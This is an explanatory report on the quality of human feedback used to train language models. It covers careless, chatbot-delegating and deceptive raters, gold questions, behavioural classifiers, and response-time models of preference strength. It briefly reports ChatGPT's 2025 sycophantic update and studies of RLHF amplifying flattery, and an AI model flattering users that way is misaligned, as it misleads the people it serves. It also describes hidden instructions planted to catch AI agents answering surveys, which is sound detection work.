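# Judging human feedback by how it was produced rather than by what it says

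## Who the raters are, how they go wrong and how they are checked

Human feedback consists of the judgments and sample texts that developers use to teach a language model how to answer people. The model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent but not a good assistant, so developers train it further on material that shows what people prefer. Paid workers, usually called raters, supply much of this material. The term covers people who judge, compare, correct or write material for training or evaluating a model, as well as crowd workers who do similar small jobs online.

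Some raters work carelessly, some hand the task to a chatbot, and a few give false judgments on purpose. Developers can look for these raters using output checks or process signals. An output check tests only the answer, for instance by comparing it with one known to be right. A process signal records how the rater produced the answer, such as the time taken or the keys pressed. Process signals are attractive because so much feedback is a single click, which looks the same whether or not the rater thought about it.

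### How ratings enter a model

Raters work under very different arrangements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes paid annotators inside managed production systems, often on crowd-work or contractor terms. Developers commonly buy the work through a vendor. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on training from human feedback, gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000 over six weeks with weekly deliveries. The buyer expects to discard more of the early batches for poor quality than of the later ones. The six people who wrote scoring criteria for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a project on training AI agents, were instead specialist colleagues of the researchers and took no outside pay. Models now supply some ratings too, but Lambert says the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest systems is unknown.

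The most familiar kind of feedback is the preference label, a rater's choice of the better of two model answers. The rater may see a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers often reduce this to A or B before training. The label is relative, so the rater has to pick the less bad answer even when both are wrong.

Preference labels train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. The standard assumption, which goes by the names of Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

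P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Then the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving the language model too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model replaces the raters in this last stage, the mistakes it learned from them affect the language model's training.

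Raters also write sample answers, which developers fine-tune the model to imitate directly before any of this scoring. ChatGPT's sample answers are "ideal responses written by humans or existing models", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

A newer form of feedback is the rubric, a list of separate criteria for a good answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. A rubric for a travel plan might give three points for staying within budget and one for naming the hotels. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), each of 402 prompts had about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria. A judge model marked the answers against them, and training on the marks raised the average score on the validation prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. A sloppy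 criterion can do more harm than a sloppy preference label, because the judge applies it to every answer the model tries for that prompt.

### What a wrong label does

One wrong label among a hundred thousand does no harm that anyone could measure. Volume and direction are what matter.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the amount of label error affects a reward model. If the label on an item is wrong with probability ρ, the expected training loss on that item is (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true preference, plus ρ times the loss against wrong ones. Ordinary training minimises the whole sum, so when ρ is high, the wrong labels influence the reward model more than the right one, and it memorises them. The language model then learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, so the errors grow in the next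 stage of training.

Nobody has a firm figure for ρ in real data. Pan and colleagues used a program to flag suspect labels in five public preference datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and nearly 48% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and 39% in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in HH-RLHF with the judgments of eight strong reward models. In about 26% of cases, at most three of the eight agreed with the human label. So the estimated noise rate for the same dataset was one and a half times as high with the first method as with the second. Neither number measures how often raters were careless. Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine a small sample of the labels. Where all eight models and most of the new annotators disagreed with the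 original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of cases to plain mislabelling and the rest to differences in taste, different standards or two bad answers.

Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error in their training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced growing shares of a training set with random labels and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark on which guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.804 with a quarter of them random, 0.757 with half and 0.532 with all. The same experiment also moved labels one step up or down the rating scale, and the score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when every label had moved.

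But those one-step moves were as likely to go up as down, so they tended to cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, writing about raters under strain, argue that if each rater's errors are independent and centred on the right answer, collecting more labels averages them out, whereas a bias that many raters share survives averaging and also passes any test of whether raters agree. Their paper offers a hypothesis about strain but no data. The general mechanism has better support. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which a bias in preference data makes a model more likely to flatter its users, and reports simulations in which flattery increased in every configuration tried.

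In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It concluded that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the clicks had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. These users had done nothing wrong, but raters who wanted to bias a model would also be acting through its reward signal.

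### Carelessness, AI assistance and deception

A careless rater answers without the reading or thought that the task needs. Careless raters include people who click at random, people who always pick the longer answer, and conscientious people at the end of a ten-hour day.

An AI-assisted answer is one to which a chatbot materially contributed, whether or not the rules allowed it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of AI use in online studies, from participants who have a chatbot translate a question or polish a sentence to those who launch an AI agent that reads the whole study, clicks through the consent form and fills in every answer. Delegation is at the far end of this range, where the rater hands over a whole answer and submits the result with little or no change.

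Whether AI assistance is a fault depends on what the developer is paying for. A rater who uses a chatbot to check a date may well give a better label. But if the developer wants a human opinion and gets a chatbot's, it pays human wages for something far cheaper and unknowingly trains one model on the habits of another. The damage is hard to detect afterwards. Rilla and colleagues note that chatbot answers vary less than human ones, so a polluted dataset can look unusually clean.

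A deceptive rater knowingly gives false judgments to change the result. Choosing the worse answer on purpose requires knowing which one is worse, so a skilled deceptive rater, unlike a careless one, reads closely and takes the normal amount of time.

Carelessness, delegation and sabotage overlap, and delegation is often a form of carelessness, but they leave different traces. Random clicking tends to be fast and often wrong, delegated text is fluent but does not come from the rater, and sabotage may show up only in the judgments themselves.

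### Checks on the answer

The main check on raters is the gold question, a task with a known correct answer that the developer mixes in with ordinary tasks. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of more than 250 papers, reports that researchers regard gold questions as one of the most objective measures of a worker's performance. It also reports that good ones are difficult and expensive to make, and that the method works poorly when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95 comments in 100 are harmless, a rater who marks everything "harmless" gets 95% of a representative set of gold questions right. With preference labels, the pairs that have an undisputed winner tend to be easy, so gold questions are least useful for testing raters on close calls, where the developer most needs a human.

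An attention check is a question that anyone reading the page would answer correctly, such as an instruction buried in a paragraph to tick "strongly disagree". It tests whether raters are reading, not how well they judge. A rater who hands the whole task to a chatbot will often pass, because the chatbot reads the page too. Researchers have therefore planted instructions in white or tiny type, which people overlook but software picks up. An answer that follows such an instruction reveals that software produced it. Rilla and colleagues warn that more advanced agents may notice the hidden instructions and ignore them.

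Developers can check whether raters agree without knowing the right answer. They give several people the same task and look for those who often disagree with the majority. One group described in the survey by Daniel and colleagues treated workers as cheats if they disagreed with the majority more than 67% of the time. This works well for tasks like counting the cars in a photograph. On questions of taste, it penalises people who honestly hold a minority view. It also fails when errors have a common source, since two raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot will probably agree even if the chatbot is wrong.

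Text detectors estimate from the wording alone whether a model wrote a passage. Rilla and colleagues object that commercial detectors are opaque and not guaranteed to work on newer models. Text detectors can't be used on preference labels, which contain no text.

### Records of the work

Process signals usually come from a script in the web page where the rater works. Daniel and colleagues list the use of such traces to predict quality and cheating under the name "fingerprinting", so the idea was well established before chatbots gave it a new purpose. (Process supervision, which trains a model on judgments of its reasoning steps, applies a related idea to models.) The main signals are these:

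| Process signal | What the log holds | What looks suspicious | An honest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Seconds from the task appearing to the answer | Too little time to read both answers | A practised rater, or an obvious choice |
| Keystrokes | Each key press and its timing | A long text with hardly any typing | Dictation software |
| Pastes | When text arrived from the clipboard, and sometimes how much | A whole answer arriving at once | A draft from a word processor |
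| Window switches | When the rater left the page and came back | An absence just before a fluent answer | Looking up a fact |
| Mouse and scrolling | Pointer movements, clicks and position on the page | The second answer never came into view | A very large screen |
| Editing record | Successive versions of the text | Finished prose with no false starts | Copying out one's own notes |

Every entry in the last column is common. The signals are behaviours that may be more frequent among people who are careless or who cheat, so none of them is direct evidence of carelessness or cheating.

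Process signals are also limited in practice because they are available only if someone recorded them at the time, while an output check can be run years later on a stored dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the preference data open to outside analysis contain prompts, answers and labels, often with timestamps and sometimes with rater identities. Time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing.

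### When a record adds anything

A record can be perfectly accurate and still tell the developer nothing new. Let y be the answer and t the process signal. Then t helps to separate careful from careless work only if

P(t | y, careful) ≠ P(t | y, careless)

where the bar means "given". Among raters who gave this very answer, the careful ones must show this signal more often, or less often, than the careless ones do.

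The "given y" part is easy to forget. Suppose careless raters finish sooner only because they write shorter comments, and everyone takes the same time to write a comment of a given length. Completion time then looks informative but adds nothing, because the developer could have counted the words. A preference label, by contrast, is a single choice between two options and contains very little evidence of how the rater made it, so a process signal could add a lot.

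In an invented example, 9% of the answers to a two-way gold question are careless. Careful raters answer correctly 90% of the time, and careless ones, who guess, 50%. A correct answer therefore lowers the probability of carelessness from 9% to about 5%. If the answer also took under five seconds, as happens with 60% of careless correct answers and 5% of careful ones, the probability rises to about 40%. The rater is still more likely than not to have been careful.

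The condition comes from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay people whose effort nobody can observe. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who sees only a result, which depends partly on the worker's effort and partly on luck. Under his informativeness principle, basing pay on a further measurement as well has value if and only if that measurement carries information about effort that the result does not already contain. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb express this using the likelihood ratio from the example above; a signal has positive value exactly when it affects that ratio.

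*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), uses burglary insurance as an illustration. A householder can make a break-in less likely but can't influence how much the burglar takes. Only the break-in is evidence about the locks, so the householder should pay a fixed deductible for each burglary and the insurer should cover the rest, however large. A signal about luck rather than effort can also be useful. For raters, one such signal is how long other people took over the same pair of answers. Spending eight seconds is weaker evidence of low effort if everyone else needed ten seconds than if they needed ninety.

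By this principle, any informative signal has some value, however noisy, if collecting and using it has no drawbacks. But Holmström was explicit that the result does not establish how much. Monitoring costs money and reduces privacy and goodwill, and a weak signal may not be worth that.

People can also fake these signals. Holmström's lecture models a worker whose measured performance is the sum of useful work and manipulation. The more strongly the employer rewards the measure, the more the worker manipulates it. A rater who learns that fast answers are penalized can click at once, wait half a minute and then submit. As more raters do this, the timings of careless raters come to resemble those of careful ones, so a difference measured under one set of rules, at one time, may not hold later or under other rules.

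The link between a signal and a fault also has to hold separately for each fault. Response time that helps identify careless raters may be useless for identifying deceptive ones, since a saboteur who reads everything takes as long as anybody else.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when bad work is rare. For example, a detector might catch 80% of bad work and wrongly flag 2% of good work. If 9% of 1,000 submissions are bad, it flags 72 of the 90 bad ones and about 18 of the 910 good ones, so about 80% of its flags are right. If only 1% are bad, the same detector flags 8 of the 10 bad ones and about 20 of the 990 good ones, so about 29% of its flags are right. For 80% of its flags to be right at the lower rate, it would have to wrongly flag only 0.2% of good work.

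So a quoted accuracy means little without an estimate of how much of the work is bad, and those estimates vary widely between settings. It also matters whether the developer is judging a submission or a person. If false flags are independent, an honest rater who completes 100 tasks under this detector has an 87% chance of getting at least one, so a rule that dismisses people after a single flag would dismiss nearly everyone who stays long enough. Counting flags works much better, because over those 100 tasks the honest rater can expect about two, while someone whose work is all bad can expect about 80.

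That depends heavily on the signals being independent, though, and process signals often aren't. A rater who drafts every answer in a word processor will paste every answer, so the same honest habit sets off the same flag each time, and a hundred of those flags are hardly better evidence than one.

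## Predicting the quality of crowd work from clicks and pauses

In *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur tested whether signals like these predict the quality of work. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs that often pay a few cents each, and logged what the workers did in the browser. They called the method task fingerprinting. At the time, more than ten years before ChatGPT, a bad crowd worker was usually someone clicking through tasks as fast as possible.

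### What the logger recorded

A script in the web page logged the time, to the millisecond, of each click, key press, scroll, mouse movement and window switch. At the end, the worker pressed a button to upload the log. Rzeszotarski and Kittur merged each unbroken run of scrolling into one event, so that workers could not look busy just by scrolling, and added a delay event for every 200 milliseconds of inactivity.

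They then reduced each log to fewer than twenty summary numbers. Some were counts of clicks, pastes, backspaces and different characters typed. Others were times, such as the pause before typing. One of these times was the gap between the time Mechanical Turk reported for the job and the time the worker spent on the page. The two can differ a lot because people often accept several jobs and leave them open. On a job that took 73 seconds on average, the mean gap was 21 seconds.

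Even willing workers did not always leave a record. No usable log arrived for 28 of the 390 submissions that Rzeszotarski and Kittur requested.

### Three tasks

In the image-tagging task, workers wrote three to five keywords for each of four pictures. To get some bad work, Rzeszotarski and Kittur told the workers in half of the jobs to pretend to be clever cheaters and do as little as possible without getting caught. Many of these workers still wrote acceptable tags, perhaps because clever cheating was harder than doing the job. Two people then read all the tags and marked 17 of the 114 submissions as clear cheating.

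A decision tree, which sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, told cheats from honest workers with 93% accuracy. Calling everyone honest would have been right 85% of the time. The tree used only the number of different characters typed and the total time. The number of different characters can be roughly worked out from the tags themselves, so only the time was clearly new information. A second model had the harder task of predicting how good the tags were. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the readers' scores (1 would be perfect and 0 no relation), and 0.46 among acceptable submissions alone.

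In the part-of-speech task, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words. About 11 were nouns, so a blank form would have been 73% correct, and workers averaged only 83%. Rzeszotarski and Kittur set a pass mark of 80%, which 116 of the 185 submissions reached. Always predicting a pass would have been right 63% of the time. A decision tree that used clicks, boxes ticked and the time gap was right 83% of the time, but the number of boxes ticked is practically part of the answer. A tree that used only scrolling, mouse movement and the time gap was right 78% of the time. This is the study's best evidence that how people work helps predict the quality of their work, even without information about their answers.

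But only 21 people produced those 185 submissions. The same person's work could appear in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it, so the predictions may have relied partly on patterns specific to individual workers. When Rzeszotarski and Kittur added each worker's identity to a model's inputs, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose from 0.33 to 0.89.

The results were weakest for passage comprehension, where workers read a text and answered nine questions. The correlation was 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Many of the successful workers had copied their answer to the one written question straight from the passage, so pasting was a sign of good work in this task.

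### CrowdScape and the trained judges

Rzeszotarski and Kittur also tried sorting the part-of-speech logs into five groups by similarity, without using any scores. Four groups contained mostly good or mostly bad work and one was mixed, but the researchers could only tell which was which by looking at the scores. Their next tool, CrowdScape (2012), was designed for this kind of inspection. Carnegie Mellon University's patent application for the tool, *System for Interactively Visualizing and Evaluating User Behavior and Output*, describes how it displays behaviour together with answers. A requester can isolate a group of people who worked similarly, form a theory about them, and test it against their answers and gold questions or the majority view.

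Kazai and Zitouni, in *Quality Management in Crowdsourcing using Gold Judges Behavior* (2016), used the behaviour of trained professional judges as the gold standard for crowd work. *MmmTurkey* (Dang, Hutson and Lease, 2016) describes the design. Crowd workers and judges did the same three tasks while software recorded 160 features of each person's behaviour, including the pauses between particular events and the number of times the person resized the window. A classifier then used the judges' behaviour to look for poor crowd workers.

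Judging work by behavior is attractive because a developer may know who its careful people are long before it knows the right answers. *Behavior-Based Evaluation Of Crowd Worker Quality*, a Microsoft patent application (Kazai, Zitouni and colleagues, 2015), explains how this might work in production. The system compares the logs of trusted workers with those of everyone else to find the features that matter, then uses them to score new work. The requester can discard a suspect answer or give it less weight, and can retrain or remove the worker.

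The judges worked on an in-house platform and the crowd on a commercial one, Clickworker, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the software or the equipment. If the trusted workers earned that status by giving right answers in the past, the system also still depends on checking workers' output, but at an earlier stage.

### How the classifier is built

The usual procedure has five steps:

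1. Log a batch of work and turn each submission into a row of features.
2. Label each row good or bad by checking the answer, using gold questions, agreement or an expert's opinion.
3. Fit a model that finds combinations of features that separate the good rows from the bad.
4. Test the model on rows it has not seen, preferably from workers it has not seen.
5. Choose a cut-off and apply the model to new work, whose answers nobody has checked.

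The second step links process signals to checks of the output. Freitas, Braga and Pontes (2018), in *Identifying Workers in a Crowdsourcing or Microtasking Platform Who Perform Low-Quality Work*, another patent application, likewise start by measuring the quality of at least some of each user's work. A behavioural model can greatly reduce the number of answers that need checking. In the image-tagging and part-of-speech tasks, Rzeszotarski and Kittur found that labels for a fifth of the submissions were enough for predictions that correlated significantly with quality. But the model learns to predict the quality label, not how carefully the person worked.

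Suppose the output check marks a share α of careful work as bad and passes a share β of careless work as good. If these mistakes have nothing to do with how people worked, then for a submission with process signal t,

P(labelled bad | t) = α + (1 − α − β) × P(careless | t)

If α is 10% and β is 50%, as in the invented two-way gold question above, a submission that is 90% likely to be careless has only a 46% chance of a bad label, and one that is 10% likely to be careless has a 14% chance. The model still ranks the two correctly, but a 50% cut-off would pass both.

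The ranking can also be wrong if mistakes in the gold answers are related to how people work. If the gold answers to the hardest questions are wrong, people who pause to think and answer correctly will be labelled as bad workers, and the model will learn to treat long pauses as a bad sign. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) found that workers' labels shifted with fatigue, the time of day and switching between tasks. A classifier trained on single answers cannot distinguish a conscientious but tired person from someone who never tried.

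Labels from experts can also make a classifier look better than it is. Halpin and Blanco (2012), in *Machine-Learning for Spammer Detection in Crowd-Sourcing*, had three experts vote on which workers were spammers, a term they used for both cheats and people unable to do the task. The experts used five facts about each worker, including average time per job and scores on gold questions. A classifier given the same five facts agreed with the experts in 97% to 98% of cases. This shows that software can reproduce the experts' rule of thumb, but not that the rule finds bad workers.

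### A harder test

*Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) tested behavioural models on 3,984 judgments in which 106 Mechanical Turk workers said whether a web page was relevant to a search topic. A judgment counted as correct if it matched an expert's. One model was a decision tree much like the one from 2011. The best purely behavioural model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it used the order of events, such as a click followed by a scroll.

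| Basis for predicting whether a judgment was correct | Accuracy when test workers could also appear in training | Accuracy on new workers |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting "correct" | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Behaviour, 2011-style decision tree | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| Behaviour, random forest on event order | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Worker's past accuracy | 69.6% | Not available |
| Past accuracy and behaviour together | 70.3% | Not available |

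The older method did worse than ignoring behaviour. This test did not exactly repeat the 2011 study, whose data and code were never public, and judging relevance is a different task. Still, the result is a reason not to expect anything like 93% elsewhere.

Behaviour added 0.7 percentage points to what the worker's record already showed. In Holmström's terms the signal was informative, but it was not worth much once the developer had a history for the worker. It was more useful for newcomers, where it gained about three points over a constant guess. It also helped when several people had judged the same page. Weighting their votes by the model's confidence gave the right answer 72% of the time, against 65% for a simple majority. (Goyal and colleagues split the data for this test by page and topic rather than by worker, so part of the gain may come from recognising individuals.)

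Errors in the expert labels probably lowered these figures. According to the University of Texas at Austin page for the dataset, the research team checked 200 documents on which the combined verdict of five workers differed from the expert's, and sorted the disagreements into types. Where the workers were right and the expert was wrong, the classifier trained on a false label.

### Moving a model to another task

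If every new task needs its own labelled sample, much of the saving disappears. Rzeszotarski and Kittur applied a model fitted to the reading task to the noun task. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with the actual scores, compared with 0.33 for the model fitted to the noun task itself. It is odd that the model from a different task did so much better, and with only 21 workers, a few consistent people could have produced either figure.

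Halpin and Blanco used two tasks that were much more alike. Workers judged search results in both, but the queries were simple names in the simple task and descriptions such as "astronauts who walked on the Moon" in the complex one. A model trained on the simple task was 83% accurate on the complex one, and a model trained on the complex task was 89% accurate on the simple one. They concluded that models carry over from complex tasks to simple ones but not the other way.

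Their own baselines suggest the opposite. Labeling nobody a spammer would have been right 72% of the time on the complex task and 87% on the simple one, so the first model beat the baseline by about 11 percentage points and the second by less than two. Decision trees did worse than the baseline in both directions. On this evidence, a developer would be unwise to move a model to a new task without checking a fresh sample of answers from that task.

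### Good workers with unusual habits

A classifier of this kind measures how closely workers resemble people who did well in the training data, so it can misjudge competent people who work differently. The most experienced workers may be among them. *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*, which draws on interviews, surveys and logs, describes highly experienced workers who use special tools and keyboard shortcuts to finish tasks faster. Someone who does everything from the keyboard will show few clicks and little mouse movement. Rzeszotarski and Kittur illustrated the 2011 method with a sample log of a "lazy" worker who types one tag, presses the tab key and types the next without looking back at the picture, but a fast typist with a good memory would leave the same log.

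Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves (2021), in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing*, warn that tracking scripts can make a page too demanding for people with weak computers or slow connections, so the monitoring could change the pauses it is meant to measure. The survey also describes work by Gadiraju and colleagues, who sorted workers by behaviour into five types rather than into good and bad. They improved accuracy by choosing workers of suitable types for each task. This approach allows for more than one way of working well, but it may still misjudge a worker whose habits fit none of the types.

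Overall accuracy hides these errors. If 5% of good workers have unusual habits and a model rejects all of them, its accuracy barely drops, but those workers lose their jobs.

### What chatbots changed

Some assumptions behind these studies no longer hold, including that passable work takes visible effort. The people Rzeszotarski and Kittur told to cheat often ended up doing the job, because faking it convincingly took about as much effort. Workers can now get a convincing answer from a chatbot with almost no effort. In the reading task, pasting meant that the worker had found the right sentence, but it may now mean that the worker never read the passage. Completion times are also harder to interpret when people use chatbots.

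Another assumption was that automated workers are crude. Rzeszotarski and Kittur suggested that requesters might detect bots by how little their behaviour varied, and could share the fingerprints of known bots, much as antivirus companies share virus signatures. The AI agents that Rilla and colleagues describe read each page and respond to its content, so their behaviour need not be so repetitive.

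The most far-reaching failure is in the training labels. In 2011, two people could read a set of image tags and see which workers had cheated. Delegated answers are often good enough to pass that kind of inspection, so they enter the training data labeled "good". A classifier trained on them would learn that good workers leave the page and come back with a finished answer.

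## Response time and repeated questions in preference ratings

Behavioural classifiers use process signals to predict whether work is good. People usually decide faster when they have a clear preference, so response time might also show how strongly a rater preferred the chosen answer, which a choice between A and B doesn't record. But speed is also a sign of poor work and, since chatbots arrived, of AI use, so a fast choice should count for more or less depending on why it was fast.

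### How preference and caution affect response time

The usual way to link choices and times is the drift-diffusion model, which comes from psychology. In this model, a person comparing answers A and B builds up noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. After τ units of thinking time, the evidence in favour of A is

E(τ) = vτ + W(τ)

where v, the drift, is how much more the person values A than B, and W(τ) is random noise whose variance grows by 1 per unit of time. The person picks A if the evidence reaches +a first and B if it reaches −a first. The barrier a therefore measures caution. Someone with a high barrier waits for more evidence, which takes longer but leads to fewer mistakes.

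If A is the better answer, so that v is positive, the model gives

P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The formula for the choice is the Bradley–Terry assumption behind ordinary reward models, with 2av as the gap between the scores. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the mean choice is tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean time leaves

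mean choice / mean time = v/a

Among equally cautious raters, this ratio is proportional to the strength of the preference. Two invented raters show what happens when caution differs:

| Rater and pair | a | v | Picks the better answer | Mean time | v/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater, close pair | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| Careful rater, clear pair | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 2 |
| Hasty rater, close pair | 0.2 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.040 | 2.5 |
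| Hasty rater, clear pair | 0.2 | 2 | 69% | 0.038 | 10 |

The careful rater's ratio is four times as high for the clear pair as for the close pair, as it should be. On the close pair, the hasty rater has the same preference as the careful one but picks almost at random, and the ratio comes out five times too high. Using one value of a for everybody would make these near-random clicks look like a strong preference, stronger even than the careful rater's preference in the clear pair.

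An estimate from choices alone has the opposite error, making a hasty rater look indifferent. It recovers 2av, which for the close pair is 1 for the careful rater and 0.2 for the hasty one. This error is less dangerous because it gives unreliable labels little influence.

The hasty rater's times also contain almost no information about the strength of a preference. The average times for the two pairs differ by 0.002, while individual times vary by about 0.03. When a is small, the mean time is close to a² however strong the preference is, so a fast click is evidence of a strong preference only if it comes from a careful rater.

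For careful raters, response times are most useful when a preference is so strong that the choices are nearly always the same. With a = 1, a rater chooses the better answer 98% of the time when v = 2 and 99.97% of the time when v = 4. A hundred choices would contain about two mistakes at v = 2 and probably none at v = 4, so they provide little evidence of which preference is stronger. But the mean response time falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.25.

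### Tests with simulated times

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, applied the drift-diffusion model to finding a person's favourite option by asking for comparisons within a limited time. Their method divides the average choice by the average time for each comparison, then fits a linear regression across all the comparisons. To test it, they fitted the model to each participant's real choices and times from three food-choice experiments, with 42, 31 and 39 participants, and used the fitted models to simulate new choices and times. Using response times made the program pick the wrong favourite less often on all three datasets. The simulated people had realistic values of v and a, but the simulations relied on the assumption that people behave as the model predicts.

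The program also dealt with only one simulated person at a time. Differences in caution are harmless in that case, because dividing all of a person's preferences by the same a leaves their order unchanged. They matter for a reward model, which learns from many raters at once. In the experiment with 42 participants, who chose between food gambles, the fitted a ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. For a preference of v = 0.5, the least cautious participant would pick the better option 67% of the time and take half a second on average. The most cautious would pick it 92% of the time and take more than four seconds. These participants knew that a camera was following their eyes, so the spread may well be wider among hurried workers paid by the task. Li and colleagues warn that times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter them.

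Another difficulty is that a developer may have only one judgment per pair, and so no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, estimate the average from the times for other pairs. If t is the estimated mean time for a pair, a simple approach is to choose the preference strength r so that r × t matches the choices. But if t is 10% too low, r comes out 11% too high. Their corrected method instead minimises the average of

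(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Here Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of r, an estimate that can come from the choices alone. When t is too low, T − t is positive on average, and the middle term cancels most of the resulting error in r. The remaining error is roughly the product of the errors in t and r₀. If t and r₀ are both 10% too low, r is about 1% too high.

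For linear reward functions, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, while the variance of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows only linearly. However, all their raters were simulated. Their most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a text-to-image dataset of about 500,000 examples, but an existing scoring model replaced human judgments, and the drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the times. In another simulation, with values of a from 0.5 to 2.5, the mean squared error ranged from 13.1 to 20.2 with choices alone and from 9.3 to 10.1 with the corrected use of times. Each run gave every simulated rater the same a, so the results don't show what happens when careful and hasty raters contribute to the same dataset.

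Reading time is a further problem for ratings of text. A recorded time includes the time people need to take in the options, which the drift-diffusion model separates from decision time. In the food experiments, this part averaged less than 0.75 seconds. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs nearly two and a half minutes for two 300-word answers, so differences in length and reading speed could easily hide a difference of a second or two in decision time. Sawarni and colleagues show that their method tolerates small errors in the allowance for reading, but note that in language tasks the right allowance may depend on the text.

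### Results with people's own times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, December 2025) does not assume that all raters work at the same speed. Its method compares times only within a group, such as all the pairs judged by one rater. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put a wider score gap between the two answers when the comparison was faster. If a rater took 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, the first pair should have the wider gap, but the method does not use the times to decide how much wider. A fixed score of zero at the bottom of each ranking pushes all the gaps to be positive, so that the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one.

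In simulations where groups of raters worked at different speeds, this method matched ordinary reward-model training with 61% to 83% of the data. A regression that treated all raters' response times as comparable did worse than ordinary training, which ignores response times.

The advantage disappeared with real raters. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers gave their preferences between texts. They ranked comparisons by response time within each worker, and within groups of similar length, and concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset. They suggest this may be because of how the task was designed. Workers also had to state how strong their preference was, judge several separate qualities and justify their choices, which lengthened the recorded times. The dataset is therefore a poor test of whether response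 time reflects preference strength, but any developer who asks for ratings and reasons on the same page would have the same problem.

Agreement between raters, which is an output measure, worked better. MultiPref has labels from four people for each comparison. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how far the four agreed, the reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 rose by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. The model also needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match ordinary training. Ranking by the workers' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight raised the score by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Measuring agreement takes several labels per comparison, whereas recording response times takes almost no extra work.

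Ranking within each rater also corrects only for stable differences between people. Suppose a rater's barrier falls from 1 in the morning to 0.2 by the evening. In the invented example above, the rater's morning choices on clear pairs take 0.48 on average and their evening choices on close pairs take 0.04, so the ranking puts the near-random evening choices at the top. Kaufmann and colleagues allow for narrower groups, such as one for each working session. This would help if the rater's care changed between sessions, but not if it declined during a session.

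The best evidence that real response times can help comes from Sun, Xu and Wei's *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (May 2026). They trained a model to predict a new person's choices from a few of that person's earlier choices, without retraining. One test used the choices and response times of the 42 people in the food-gamble experiment. For participants whose data the model had not seen in training, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. In a separate test with simulated people, response times greatly improved predictions for unfamiliar kinds of preference but slightly worsened them for familiar ones.

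The theory behind this model sets a at 1/2 for everyone. Sun and colleagues justify this by treating each person's caution as part of the size of that person's preferences. This reproduces the choices, but the response times are off by a factor of 4a². The error doesn't affect predictions of which option one person will pick, because it rescales all of that person's preferences equally. In a reward model that pools raters, however, it would again make haste look like strong preference. The result also comes from options people can take in at a glance, so it may not hold for long chatbot answers.

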